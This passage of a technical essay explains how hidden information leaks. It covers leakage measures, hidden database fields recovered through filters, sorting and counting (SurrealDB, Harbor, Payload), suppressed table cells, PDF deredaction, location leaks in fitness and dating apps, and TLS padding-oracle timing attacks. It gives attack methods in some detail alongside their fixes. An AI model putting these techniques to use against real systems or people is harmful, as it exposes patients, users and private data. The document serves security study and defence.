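Min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage are equal here because all eight conditions are equally likely. They can differ when some conditions are more likely than others, as in the kidney stone example.

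### Testing fields together

In the table, the figures in bits for the department and the length add up to the figure for both. They add up because the condition splits into two independent parts, the department and the choice within it, and each field depends on only one of them. Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage adds up in such cases, but fields in real systems are rarely this separate.

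Adding up the bits that each field reveals can overstate a leak. For example, if a department's name and door number each reveal 2 bits, together they still reveal only 2, because the door number gives the same information as the name.

The dangerous error is to underestimate the leak by measuring each field separately. Suppose the secret is a single bit *s*, and the system generates a random bit *r* that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever *s* is. One field shows *r*. A second shows the exclusive-or of *s* and *r*, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The second field is also equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *s* is, so every measure above gives exactly zero for each field alone. But an observer who sees both fields can recover *s* with certainty, because *s* equals *r* when the second field is 0 and is the opposite of *r* when it is 1.

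A clinic could do something close to this by accident. It might add a random number of minutes to each visit length on the driver's list and record that number in a maintenance log. Testing the list alone would find little and testing the log alone would find nothing, even though subtracting the logged minutes from the listed ones gives the true visit lengths. Testing pairs of fields can also miss a leak, because a secret can be split across three fields so that any two reveal nothing about it.

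Issa and colleagues discuss a scheme that looks safe for a similar reason. Suppose the clinic publishes a patient's answers to 20 yes/no health questions after tossing a coin to decide whether to reverse all of them. If the true answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, each published answer is right only half the time, and no scheme could do better when judged by the number of wrong answers. But there are only two possibilities for the whole set, so an observer has a 50% chance of guessing all 20 answers on the first attempt and needs at most two attempts. Maximal leakage is 19 bits out of 20. An observer who already knows one true answer can work out the other 19.

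The remedy is to treat the whole combination of fields as one output *y* and apply the formulas to *y*. The drawback is that there can be many combinations. Four departments, two lengths and 60 possible arrival minutes already make 480. The combination should include any field that the same observer could get from another channel.

### What repetition does to noise

All these figures assume the observer sees only one output. If the observer can see more outputs from the same secret, random variation protects the secret much less.

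Suppose that a server takes 5 milliseconds longer to reply for one of two secrets, and that each reply also has random noise with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, following the usual bell curve. The observer averages *n* measurements and picks a secret according to which side of the midpoint between the two expected times the average falls on. If the gap is Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

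chance of error = Φ( −Δ√n / 2σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With one measurement the observer is wrong 48% of the time, scarcely better than tossing a coin. Averaging 400 independent measurements shrinks the noise to 2.5 milliseconds, which is exactly the distance from either expected time to the midpoint, and the error falls to about 16%. After 1,600 measurements it is about 2%.

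The number of measurements an observer needs grows with the square of the noise, so a defender who doubles the noise only quadruples that number. Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, gives an example in which an attacker needs 1,000 measurements to break an encryption routine whose running time has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second, which would have to average several seconds per operation, raises the number to about ten million. Kocher thought most attackers could not collect that many, but still did not consider it an adequate margin of security.

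The calculation assumes that the noise is new each time. If the clinic picks a random adjustment for each patient once and keeps it, a driver who averages a year of visits still has that adjustment in the result. But subtracting one measurement from another removes any noise they share. *Timeless Timing Attacks*, by Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, treats a reply time as the sum of processing time, transmission time and jitter, the random variation along the way. Two requests that travel in the same packet have the same jitter on the way to the server. By comparing the order of the replies, the researchers detected differences about a hundred times smaller than ordinary timing over the internet allows. Measuring noise on separate requests can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

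### Advantage and base rates

Many questions about a secret have a yes or no answer, such as whether a patient has kidney failure, or whether somebody else has already sent the same prompt to a service with a shared cache. The usual figure for these is *advantage*:

advantage = (rate of "yes" when the answer is yes) − (rate of "yes" when the answer is no).

Suppose a driver guesses "kidney failure" after every long visit to the kidney department, which means guessing it for 90% of patients with kidney failure and 10% of those with stones. The driver's advantage is the difference between these rates, 0.8. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines advantage through a game in which a coin toss decides whether an observer gets a record used to train a model or one from the general population. If the observer guesses the source correctly with probability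 *p*, the advantage is 2*p* − 1. This formula also gives 0.8 for the driver if the two conditions are equally likely. The timing rule above, with its error of 16% after 400 measurements, has an advantage of 0.68.

With more than two possible secrets, each pair has its own advantage. The clinic's two visible fields separate kidney failure from eczema perfectly, with an advantage of 1, but separate the two kidney conditions with an advantage of only 0.8. *Bayes Security* (2020) generalises the idea to many secrets and unequal priors, and places its measure between the average and the worst case.

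The coin toss in the game makes "yes" and "no" equally common, which is seldom true outside it. How often a "yes" is right depends on how many false candidates there are for each true one. Call that number γ. Then, as Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, set out,

chance that a "yes" is right = T / (T + γF),

where T is the rate of "yes" for true candidates and F the rate for false ones. In the department where 5% of passengers have kidney failure, γ is 19. A long visit then means kidney failure with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 19 × 0.1), or 32%, although the advantage is still 0.8.

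Jayaraman and colleagues give a starker case, in which an observer says "yes" to about 99% of true candidates and 1% of false ones, for an advantage of 0.98. With 100 false candidates for each true one, only about half of the observer's "yes" answers are right. They conclude that advantage grossly overestimates the threat here. They are right that a "yes" leaves much uncertainty, but "overestimates" seems too strong, because a "yes" raises the chance that a candidate is a true one from about 1% to about 50%. An employer choosing among applicants may act on a 50% suspicion.

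An observer can also work around a low base rate by saying "yes" only when the evidence is strong. Jayaraman and colleagues ran experiments with ten outsiders for every member of the training data. Their best method could pick out some members of a set of shopping records, with 97.5% of its "yes" answers correct. Such an observer rarely says "yes", so its advantage can be tiny even when a few people are seriously exposed. They also compared two older methods on evenly mixed candidates. Both were right about 73% of the time when they said "yes", but one had an advantage of 0.62 and the other 0.04, because the second said "yes" to far fewer people.

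Two long visits by the same passenger raise the probability of kidney failure from 32% to 81%, if their lengths vary independently. The even split is sometimes realistic. For example, *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes an observer who knows that a person took part in one of two medical studies, each on a different condition, but not which one. A sensible report gives T and F separately, so that readers can use the γ that fits their own case.

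### Assumptions behind the numbers

The guessing chances and mutual information depend on the prior, and the clinic's prior may differ from the driver's. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argue in *Belief in Information Flow* that measuring leakage as a drop in uncertainty fails when the observer starts from a mistaken belief. Suppose a driver is 98% sure that a passenger has kidney stones, but the passenger has kidney failure. A long visit reduces the driver's confidence in stones to about 84%. The driver has moved towards the truth but is less certain than before, so a measure of reduced uncertainty would record a negative leak. Clarkson and colleagues instead model how the observer's beliefs change. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone similarly extend min-entropy leakage to observers who rely on social-network gossip that may be wrong or out of date.

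Correct outside knowledge can increase or reduce the leak. If the passenger has already mentioned a kidney problem, the driver learns nothing new from the department. But a driver who knows the random bit *r* in the exclusive-or example can work out the secret from a field that scored zero. Maximal leakage needs no prior, but it has the same problem, because its guarantee covers only facts that are linked to the output solely through the secret. Issa and colleagues define a conditional version, L(X→Y|Z), for an observer who has further information Z. Deciding what to include in Z is the least mechanical part of an auditor's work, and probably the easiest to get wrong.

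The basic formulas treat a guess that embarrasses someone the same as one that loses them their job. A *gain function* can separate the two by giving each guess a value, for instance ten points for correctly naming a stigmatised condition and one point for any other. The leakage is then the increase in the observer's best expected score. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites a result, nicknamed the "miracle" theorem, that for any gain function that never gives a negative score, the worst leakage over all priors is no greater than the worst min-entropy leakage. If that maximum is small, leakage is therefore also small when some guesses do more harm than others. However, the theorem limits only the factor by which the score increases. A leak of one bit may turn a chance of one in a million into two in a million, or 40% into 80%, so somebody still has to judge whether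 the resulting risk is acceptable.

The same leak can look large when measured as a factor and small when measured as a difference. If an output raises the chance of guessing a password from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the difference is less than 0.001 but the factor is a million. Issa and colleagues prefer the factor because passwords and keys start out hard to guess.

So far we have assumed that the probabilities P(y|x) are known. For most systems we have to estimate them by running the system many times with known secrets, and small samples give misleading estimates. Suppose a tester times 100 visits to the nearest second and no two have the same length. A table of the results matches each length to exactly one condition, which suggests a complete leak. But most new visits have lengths that are not in the table, so it predicts their conditions little better than guessing. An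 estimate therefore has to be scored on runs that were not used to build it.

Cherubin and colleagues found that the number of examples needed to estimate leakage depends heavily on the method. In one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, simple counting needed 35,016 examples to converge. A nearest-neighbour method, which guesses the secret behind the closest output seen before, needed 333. This method works well when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret, as with times or power readings. On a system designed to break that pattern, counting needed 22,908 examples and the nearest-neighbour method 29,863. No estimator is guaranteed to be accurate on a finite sample for every system, so Cherubin and colleagues recommend running several and keeping the one that converges fastest.

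Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest secret, and that estimation is not feasible without a lower limit on that probability. An auditor who can set the secret should be able to avoid some of these extra samples by testing each value equally often, because maximal leakage doesn't depend on how common each value is. The number of runs needed still rises with the number of possible outputs, which grows with each field added to the joint test. A classifier's failure to recover the secret from those runs doesn't set an upper limit on the leak, because a better classifier, or the same one with more examples, might succeed.

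## Redacting records, documents and locations

When chance or an unknown mechanism links the visible fields to the secret, a defender has to estimate the leak from many runs. In databases, published tables, documents and maps, the link is often a fixed rule, such as a sort order, a sum or the width of a letter. The defender can then often calculate the leak by hand.

### Hidden columns in databases

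Imagine that the clinic gives the transport firm's dispatcher an account on its patient database and hides the condition column from that account. The dispatcher's queries can still contain a filter, which selects rows, and a sort order. A careless database handles such a query in this order:

1. It finds the rows that pass the filter.
2. It sorts them.
3. It assembles the columns for the reply and blanks any that the account may not see.

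The first two steps use the true conditions, because the blanking comes last. If the dispatcher filters for kidney failure, the reply is a list of names beside an empty column, and every patient listed has kidney failure. The dispatcher can also filter for one patient and one condition together. The reply then contains a row if the patient has that condition and is empty otherwise. The security firm elttam calls this a filter oracle in *plORMbing your Django ORM*.

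An observer can quickly work out a hidden value from yes/no answers when the filter accepts partial matches. A secret of 64 characters, each one of 16 possible symbols, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try one by one. But an observer who can ask whether the secret starts with a given string can find each character in at most 15 questions, or 960 for the whole secret. Blocking partial matches is not enough if the filter still accepts "greater than" and "less than", because each comparison can halve the remaining possibilities. *ORM Leaking More Than You Joined For* (Brown, 2025) describes a client of elttam whose developer had disabled the text-matching functions but left the comparisons. The testers still recovered the full value of a sensitive field.

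Sorting by a hidden column reveals less at first. If ten patients all have different values in that column, the sorted list shows which of 3,628,800 possible orders they fall in. That is almost 22 bits of information about the group, but it may reveal little about any one patient. The leak becomes much worse if the observer can add records. A record with a known value serves as a marker, because its place in the list shows which hidden values are higher and which are lower. Fourteen well-chosen markers are always enough to find a hidden four-digit number.

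### SurrealDB's sort order

Until June 2026, the open-source database SurrealDB could reveal the order of hidden values. Its administrators can hide a field from some users while leaving the rest of each record readable. According to the advisory reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53781* (2026), when one of these users sorted by a hidden field, the field came back empty in every row, as intended, but the rows were still sorted by the hidden values.

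The leak came from using an index to speed up sorting. An index is a separate copy of a column's values in sorted order, with a pointer from each value to its row. SurrealDB's query planner, which chooses how to run a query, sorted the results by reading the rows in index order. The database checked permissions afterwards, when it assembled each row for the reply, so it emptied the hidden field but kept the rows in the order of that field's values. SurrealDB already had a guard that kept hidden fields out of filters, but the developers had never applied it to sorting.

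The leak occurred only if the hidden field had an index, and users saw the order of only those records they could already read. GitLab's *GHSA-h4h3-3rfj-x6fq* (2026) lists the affected versions as 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.1.5, and gives a severity of 4.3 out of 10. That score seems fair for a user who learns only a ranking, but low for one who can also add records to the table, since according to the advisory such a user can narrow the hidden values towards exact ones.

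In version 3.1.5, the planner no longer uses the index to sort by a field that the user is not allowed to see. The database now empties the field before sorting, so the order no longer depends on the hidden values. The developers also closed a fallback path with the same fault and added a test to catch the fault if it returns. For users who could not upgrade, the advisory suggested switching to the older query engine, which already sorted after redaction, or removing the index from the hidden field.

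SurrealDB's developers had to block other uses of hidden fields besides sorting. OSV's *CVE-2024-58367* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists several earlier ones, including filters, renamed fields and clauses of update commands. GitLab's *GHSA-c8jx-96c9-8xrp* (2026) describes a leak through counting. A user could ask how many records had a guessed value in a hidden field, and the database counted the matching index entries without checking the permission. The same query returned nothing when the user made the database ignore the index. A tester can look for such differences by running a query in two ways that should give the same result.

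According to GitLab's *GHSA-6g9v-7gq3-p2c6* (2026), some failed calculations on a hidden field also produced an error message that contained the field's value. GitLab's *GHSA-hv6h-hc26-q48p* (2026) describes another leak, in which a user could reach a record's hidden fields by following a link from another record.

| Use of the hidden field in SurrealDB | What a user could learn | Version with the fix |
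|---|---|---|
| Filters, renamed fields, update clauses | The field's contents | 2.0.4 |
| Counting matches through an index | Whether any record has a guessed value | 3.1.0 |
| Calculations that end in an error | The value itself | 3.1.0 |
| Sorting through an index | The order of the values | 3.1.5 |

### Harbor and Payload

The same mistake is common in web applications, which often let users search and filter data without direct access to the database. Most use an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that turns instructions in the application's programming language into database queries. Brown argues that developers trust the ORM to block malicious queries and forget to decide which fields users may query.

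Payload, a content management system, had this fault in 2023. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-30843* (2023), anyone with access to a document could work out its hidden fields by brute force. Version 1.7.0 fixed the fault, and the suggested workaround was to remove any filter on a hidden field before running the query. In November 2025, Directus, a similar system, disclosed a variant that didn't require naming a hidden field. Brown reports that Directus's general search of user records also covered login tokens and two-factor authentication secrets, so a search term could match text that the response left out.

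Harbor, a store for packaged software, shows how hard it is to fix such a filter by listing what it must refuse. GitLab's *CVE-2025-30086* (2025) reports that an administrator could filter the list of users by any column. The columns included the password hash, a scrambled form of the password kept for checking log-ins, and the salt, a random value used in the scrambling. An administrator may create and delete accounts but should not be able to learn anyone's password hash, which can help to recover a password that its owner uses elsewhere. Brown's team found the flaw in under 20 minutes.

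Harbor's developers needed three attempts to close it:

- Version 2.13.0 had a deny list. The developers marked the hash and the salt as unsuitable for filtering, and Harbor dropped any filter on a marked field. But Harbor checked only the first field name in a request, while its ORM, Beego, acted on the last. A request could name a harmless field first and a forbidden one second.
- A test release of version 2.13.1 limited how many parts a request could have, which was meant to leave room for one field and one comparison. Harbor itself added the comparison for approximate matches, however, so a forbidden field could take the free place.
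- Version 2.14.0 accepts only seven named comparisons in that place. Brown calls this the final patch.

Both failed patches interpreted the user's text one way when checking it, but Beego interpreted it differently when running it. An allowlist is safer because a misread request usually matches nothing on it and fails. GitLab lists 2.12.4 and 2.13.1 as fixed, but Brown shows how to bypass the test release of 2.13.1 and credits the fix to 2.14.0. The final 2.13.1 may include changes that its test release lacked, so an administrator running it should check the code for the list of allowed comparisons rather than rely on the version number.

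### Permission for every use

All these faults break one rule: permission to see a field has to cover every use of the field, and not just its display. Filtering, sorting, counting, following links, calculating and reporting errors are all uses. In the terms of noninterference, let D and D′ be two copies of a database that differ only in values hidden from a certain account. Then for every query q that the account can run,

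q(D) = q(D′).

The simplest way to satisfy the rule is to blank the hidden values before doing anything else with the query. These queries run more slowly because the database can't use its index for them, and the dispatcher can no longer search by condition.

Some applications have good reason to let people search a field they can't read. For example, a shop may let customers find an order by typing its confirmation code. Each search discloses whether the code exists, so the shop has to use long random codes and limit attempts. It should also accept only whole codes, because partial matches would let someone work out a code one character at a time.

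### Hidden cells in published tables

A table of totals contains no names and seems safer than a database account, but its sums can undo a redaction. The clinic might publish how many patients it treated for each of three conditions and hide the middle figure because the condition carries a stigma:

| Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | hidden | 15 | 47 |

The hidden figure is 47 − 20 − 15 = 12.

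Statistical offices prevent this with *complementary suppression*, which means hiding further cells that are harmless in themselves so that nobody can recover the sensitive one by subtraction. Hiding the figure for condition 3 as well would leave only the sum of the two, which is 27. In a table with column totals too, a second hidden cell in the same row is not enough. Each of the two columns then has just one hidden cell, and its total gives that cell away. The usual pattern is therefore a rectangle of four hidden cells, so that every row and column with a gap has at least two:

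| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | a | b | 10 |
| Kidney stones | c | d | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 15 | 24 |

The totals give four equations:

a + b = 10, c + d = 14, a + c = 9, b + d = 15.

Four equations would normally fix four unknowns, but the last one follows from the other three, because the rows and the columns add up to the same 24 patients. One number stays free. Written in terms of a, the other cells are

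b = 10 − a, c = 9 − a, d = 5 + a.

No count can be negative, so a can be any whole number from 0 to 9, and each value gives a table that fits the published totals. Likewise, b must be between 1 and 10, c between 0 and 9, and d between 5 and 14.

The width of the interval depends on the totals. Let R be the total of a's row, C the total of its column and R′ the total of the other row. Then

max(0, C − R′) ≤ a ≤ min(R, C).

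If the same 24 patients were split 23 to 1 between North and South, a would be at least 23 − 14 = 9 and at most 10. All four cells would still be hidden, but the reader would know that nearly every patient with kidney failure lives in the North. In larger tables, the reader first subtracts the visible cells from the totals, then uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest possible value of each hidden cell.

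An interval is too narrow when revealing any value in it would do about as much harm as revealing the true one. If the clinic hid a cell because its count was small, an interval from 1 to 3 protects nobody. For amounts of money, the relative width matters more. If a competitor can place a firm's turnover between £980,000 and £1,020,000, the competitor knows it to within about 2%, and hiding the exact figure has achieved very little. Statistical offices therefore set a minimum distance on each side of the true value, commonly a percentage of it, and hide more cells until the interval extends at least that far in both directions.

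A reader with other information can narrow even a wide interval. A nurse in the South who knows that b is 6 can fill in the whole table: a is 4, c is 5 and d is 9. The clinic's habits also narrow the interval. If the clinic always prints zeros and hides only larger counts, a cannot be 0, and it cannot be 9 because c would then be 0, so a must be from 1 to 8. A second table with some of the same totals, or last month's version of this one, can add an equation that determines the free number.

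The values inside the interval are not equally likely either. If kidney failure is equally common in both districts, the probability of each value of a can be found by counting the ways to choose which 9 of the 24 patients live in the North. There is then about a 91% chance that a is between 2 and 5, and about a one in 130,000 chance that it is 9. A table can therefore pass a test that checks only the ends of the interval and still let a reader make a good estimate of the hidden figure.

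### Names in redacted documents

In a PDF, the widths of the hidden letters must add up to the width of the redacted gap, which rules out any candidate name that doesn't fit. The tiny shifts that Microsoft Word leaves in the positions of the visible letters rule out more candidates.

Bland and colleagues measured the leak by simulation. They took text from an archive of 1.86 million New York Times articles, picked places where a surname occurred, and put each of 151,671 American surnames there in turn. Each time, they removed the name, left a gap of the same width and recorded the positions of the remaining letters. An observer who knows only that the missing word is a surname then looks at the names that would leave the same positions and guesses the one most common in three US states' voter registers. The table gives the share of correct guesses for text in 10-point type.

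| Origin of the PDF | Times New Roman | Arial | Calibri |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shifts, as from Google Docs | 28% | 28% | 66% |
| Word 2007 to 2016 | 59% | 58% | 81% |
| Word 2019 to 2021 | 53% | 51% | 79% |

Calibri, which became the default font of Microsoft Office in 2007, leaks the most information because its letters vary more in width. In Courier, where every letter has the same width, the gap reveals only the number of letters. If all surnames are equally likely, this provides 2.9 of the 17.2 bits needed to identify one. Redacted numbers are similarly protected because the digits in most fonts are equally wide.

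The length of the candidate list makes an even bigger difference than the font. The observer's best success rate for a first name and surname together was 38%. For one of 566 equally likely country names, it was 77% in Times New Roman from the width alone and 94% with Word's shifts.

Real documents gave far fewer exact answers. Bland and colleagues searched several public collections, including records released under the Freedom of Information Act and reports by US government inspectors. They limited the attack to redactions that came first on their line in PDFs with Word's pattern of shifts. That left 778 redactions, nearly all of names, which they compared with a list of about seven million entries. Nothing on the list fitted 422 of them. Of the remaining 356, only 8 had a single match, and 5 of those came from a small group where the hidden word was an acronym, a country or a nationality.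 Bland and colleagues describe deredacting hundreds of real-world redactions, which is true only in the sense that they ruled out most of the candidates for each.

Ruling out candidates can still be a serious leak. In the Freedom of Information records, half of the redactions that matched any name matched 494 or fewer. The later version by Bland and colleagues estimates that a typical Word document narrows 3.9 million combinations of initial and surname to about 200. A list of 200 names is of little use to a stranger, but a colleague who knows that the hidden person is one of 50 people in an office will often find that only one of them fits. An empty result is less reassuring than it seems, because it usually means that the list lacked the right form of the name.

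The researchers checked their method on names that stood alone in two court documents where the text had survived under the black box. The true name was among the matches both times, but it was only the 14th most common of 24 in one case and the 127th of 210 in the other, so guessing the most common match would have failed. The rest of the sentence could improve the ranking, for example by making a judge's name more likely than a witness's. In 2022 Bland and colleagues found language-processing tools too imprecise for this. In a March 2024 comment under Schneier on Security's *using llms to unredact text* (2024), a reader signing as Maxwell Bland wrote that the team had tried a large language model. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 2022 finding may no longer hold.

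Long redactions resist this kind of attack. In a sample of 100 real redactions, 52 were personal names and 26 were phrases with too many possible wordings to test. Kaur describes an email in the Epstein files whose opening line runs into a black box almost two lines long. A reader can tell from the width of the box roughly how much text is missing, but hardly anything about what it said.

The best protection is to replace the name in the original file before making the PDF, as the US National Security Agency advises, so that the name's letters never affect the layout. Turning the page into an image afterwards helps less. In a test with ten lines of text, the candidate names produced an average of 2,017 different gap widths in the PDF and 252 in an image at 300 dots per inch, which lowers the leak from about 11 bits to 8. At 600 dots per inch, 377 widths remained. Bland and colleagues consider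 these figures a minimum, because the grey pixels at the edges of letters may carry more information. Replacing a name can also shift the text around it, and some courts and agencies forbid any change outside the redaction. For them, the advice is to redact the whole line, or enough of the neighbouring words to make guessing hard.

### Clues from context

The redaction failures that drew the most attention in 2025 and 2026 were in the Epstein files. They mainly involved text left under the black boxes or unredacted copies elsewhere, but correlated fields also played a part. *Behind The File Redactions, A Rogue's Gallery Of Epstein Cronies*, published by the National Memo, a partisan outlet, describes how its writers put names to redacted people over six months in 2026. Often they found an unredacted copy of the same message. In other cases they relied on context, such as when they linked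 one hidden correspondent to a person who had sent a visible email about the same foreign city a few days later.

A reader can make this kind of inference even when the redaction software has no flaw. The date, the place and the other party to the conversation each fit many people, but together they may fit only one. The inference is also easy to get wrong. The National Memo gives no error rate, and a reader can't know how many other people would fit the same clues. This makes little difference to the redactor, because a wrong guess can harm someone unconnected to the matter. A name is safer if the redactor checks which remaining details in each document an acquaintance would recognise, and whether another document in the same release supplies the missing one.

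### Distances that reveal a location

Fitness apps such as Strava let people publish the routes of their runs and rides. Many routes start at home, so the apps offer privacy zones, which hide the part of a route near a given address from other users. Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away*, showed that the activity's distance can undo this protection.

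The arithmetic is the same as in the table with one hidden cell. If an app reports a run of 5,000 metres and the visible line on the map measures 4,400, the runner covered 600 metres inside the zone. Someone who left and returned by the same street must live about 300 metres along it from the point where the line disappears. On a road with no turnings, that narrows the address to a few houses. A town may have several possible streets, but another run that leaves the zone in a different direction gives a second distance, and few addresses fit both.

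Dhondt and colleagues used regression to predict the hidden location from these distances, street maps and the points where routes entered the zones. They tested the attack on 1.4 million Strava activities and found the protected place for up to 85% of the zones. The attack succeeded less often against larger zones, and more often where streets were sparse or a user's activities set off in many directions. An active user in the countryside may therefore get less protection than the circle on the map suggests. The researchers reported their findings to the major fitness networks and proposed six countermeasures, all of which make the apps somewhat less useful. For example, an app that counts only the visible part of a run closes the leak but understates how far the user ran.

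Dating apps show distances because users want to know who is nearby. One distance places a person on a circle around the observer, and distances measured from three places that don't lie on one line narrow this to a single point. Apps therefore often round the distance or leave it out of the profile, but many also let users search within a chosen radius. If the app applies that radius to exact positions, an observer can work out the precise distance by finding the radius at which the person starts to appear in the results.

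In *Swipe Left for Identity Theft* (2024), Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues manually examined the screens of 15 dating apps and the data sent between each app and its server. Six of the apps revealed enough to pinpoint another user's location. The traffic also contained personal details that the apps never displayed, so these details were redacted only on the screen.

TechCrunch (2024) named the six apps as Badoo, Bumble, Grindr, happn, Hinge and Hily, and reported that in the worst cases users could be located to within about two metres. Bumble told TechCrunch that it learned of the findings in early 2023 and resolved the problems quickly. Hily accepted that the method was possible in principle but said that the app's other defences made the method unworkable in practice. TechCrunch also reported that the apps the researchers contacted about the search limit had since changed how it worked,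 by rounding users' coordinates to three decimal places of a degree.

As in SurrealDB, the order of the steps matters. If an app rounds the position first and calculates every distance and search result from the rounded position, an observer can recover only that rounded position, however many searches they make. Rounding coordinates to three decimal places of a degree creates a grid with north-south steps of about 111 metres. That hides which house somebody is in on a city street, but it can still identify a farmhouse if there are no other buildings for several hundred metres around.

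## Hiding a message while its timing stays visible

A database can blank a hidden column before doing anything else with a query, but some programs need the secret to do their work. A server has to decrypt a message to check whether it is valid, a log-in service has to look up the account, and a browser has to consult its history to colour a link. In each case, developers showed outsiders the same answer whatever the secret was, but the time the program took still depended on the secret.

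### Padding errors in TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In one of its main methods, called CBC mode, the sender prepares a message in three steps:

1. The sender computes a short code from the message and a key shared with the receiver, and appends it. Nobody without the key can compute the right code for an altered message, so this message authentication code (MAC) reveals tampering.
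2. The cipher works on blocks of 8 or 16 bytes, so the sender fills up the last block with padding in a fixed pattern. One byte of padding has the value 0, two bytes are 1 and 1, and three are 2, 2 and 2.
3. The sender encrypts the blocks, mixing each one with the encrypted block before it.

The receiver decrypts the blocks, checks and removes the padding, then checks the MAC. A padding error means the decrypted text does not end in one of the permitted patterns.

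*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that reporting this error can reveal the message. The sender computes the MAC before adding the padding, so the receiver has to process the padding before it can check for tampering. An attacker on the network can alter one encrypted block to change the next decrypted block in a predictable way. The attacker cannot read the result, but can tell from the reported padding error, or its absence, whether a guess about the last byte was right. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding it takes 128 attempts on average. The attacker can then find the other bytes one at a time, so a whole 8-byte block takes about 1,024 attempts, even though it has 2⁶⁴ possible values. Guessing a hidden database field one character at a time reduces the number of attempts in the same way.

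TLS had some protection against this. A padding error ended the session and the next session used a new key, so the attacker had only one attempt, with a 1 in 256 chance of learning the last byte. Vaudenay found the attack much more promising against WTLS, a variant for mobile phones, which sent its padding warnings unencrypted and seldom ended the session.

TLS 1.0 had separate error codes for bad padding and a bad MAC. It encrypted them, so an attacker on the network could not tell them apart. But a server may write its errors to a log, and OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004) warns that such a log would be enough for the attack. The remedy was to use one code for both errors, which Dierks and Rescorla (2008) made compulsory in *RFC 5246*, the standard for TLS 1.2. They also forbade the old padding code.

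### One error message, two response times

OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, had adopted the single code years before that standard. Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues (2003), in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*, found that the reply time still distinguished the two errors. The server stopped at once if the padding was wrong, but otherwise computed the MAC over the whole message, which took longer. The researchers increased the difference by sending the longest message that TLS allows.

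The server answered across a local network with two switches and a firewall, taking 21.57 milliseconds on average for bad padding and 23.63 for a bad MAC. The spread was just under 2 milliseconds. Under the error formula given earlier for averaged measurements, an observer who times one reply would pick the wrong error about 29% of the time, and one who averages 16 replies would do so about 1% of the time. Canvel and colleagues noted that the difference was even easier to identify in the OpenSSL versions with the single error code than in earlier ones.

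Each attempt still destroyed a session, so they chose a secret that a program sends again and again. Microsoft's Outlook Express logged in separately for each mail folder whenever it checked for new messages, and it carried on despite the errors. For a password that was an eight-letter dictionary word, they calculated that 166 sessions gave an even chance of success. With five folders and a check every minute, that takes about half an hour. (The researchers had to stop the server from offering the cipher that Outlook Express preferred, which needs no padding.)

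Canvel and colleagues blamed the protocol for the flaw, which some people had called an implementation mistake. They argued that the protocol left room for so many mistakes, and that an error had survived a year after the first repair. They recommended adding the padding first and computing the MAC over the padded message, so that the receiver could reject a forgery before checking its padding. Vaudenay had proposed the same order. As a quicker repair, they suggested that servers perform a MAC check even when the padding is wrong.

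### A channel thought too small to exploit

In the standards for TLS 1.1 and 1.2, Dierks and Rescorla advise the quicker repair: if the padding is bad, the server can act as if there were none and compute the MAC anyway. They acknowledge that the time still depends slightly on the length of the data, but write that this remaining channel "is not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". They offer no measurement to support this, citing only the large block size of existing MACs and the small size of the timing signal.

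AlFardan and Paterson (2013) measured the timing difference in *Lucky Thirteen*. The hash function inside the MAC processes data in 64-byte blocks. A message of up to 55 bytes takes four rounds and one of 56 to 119 bytes takes five, so one extra byte at the boundary adds a full round, which lasts less than a microsecond. TLS puts 13 bytes of header in front of the data it hashes. With a 20-byte MAC, an attacker can choose a message length at which two or more bytes of valid padding leave at most 55 bytes to hash, while any other ending leaves 56 or 57. The standard's first reason for confidence, the large block size, was therefore partly mistaken. Most changes in length don't affect the time, but an attacker who can choose the length can place the message at a boundary where a one-byte change does.

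In a first experiment, the researchers tried to tell which of two chosen messages a server running OpenSSL was processing. The messages differed by at least four rounds, and the median reply times were about 2.5 microseconds apart on a local network. With one timing, the researchers identified the message 75.6% of the time, an advantage of 0.51. Their success rate rose to 91.4% with eight timings and 100% with 128.

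Reading unknown text is harder, because the cases differ by only one round and the attacker must first find two bytes at once. With 128 timings for each of the 65,536 combinations, a 16-byte block takes about 8.4 million sessions, which AlFardan and Paterson estimated would take 64 hours in their laboratory. They did not run this full attack against TLS, but when they already knew one byte, they recovered its neighbour 93% of the time after 32,768 sessions and 100% of the time after 65,536.

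The estimate in the standard was not absurd for ordinary web traffic. The page on which AlFardan and Paterson answer questions about the attack grants that in its current form it poses no significant danger to ordinary users, because the attacker must be close to the target and able to generate enough sessions. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2013) likewise places it on the theoretical side for standard TLS. But the number of sessions falls quickly when the circumstances change:

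- If the secret uses an encoding with only 64 possible characters, as many web cookies do, a block takes about 524,000 sessions.
- If a malicious web page also makes the victim's browser open the connections and shifts the cookie's position, each character takes about 8,200.
- In DTLS, a version of TLS for traffic such as voice calls, an error need not end the session, so one session is enough. The attacker can also send several copies of a forged message in quick succession, and their delays add up.

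AlFardan and Paterson had developed this last technique for an earlier attack, described in *Plaintext-Recovery Attacks Against Datagram TLS* (2012). In the new experiments, using ten copies at a time, they recovered two unknown bytes in 93% of trials. They consider the attack on DTLS fully practical even from a distance, because the attacker can amplify the signal as much as needed.

Another group had noticed essentially the same channel in 2012. According to AlFardan and Paterson, the group considered the timing difference too small to measure over a network and used the channel only to infer message lengths.

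### Repairing the time

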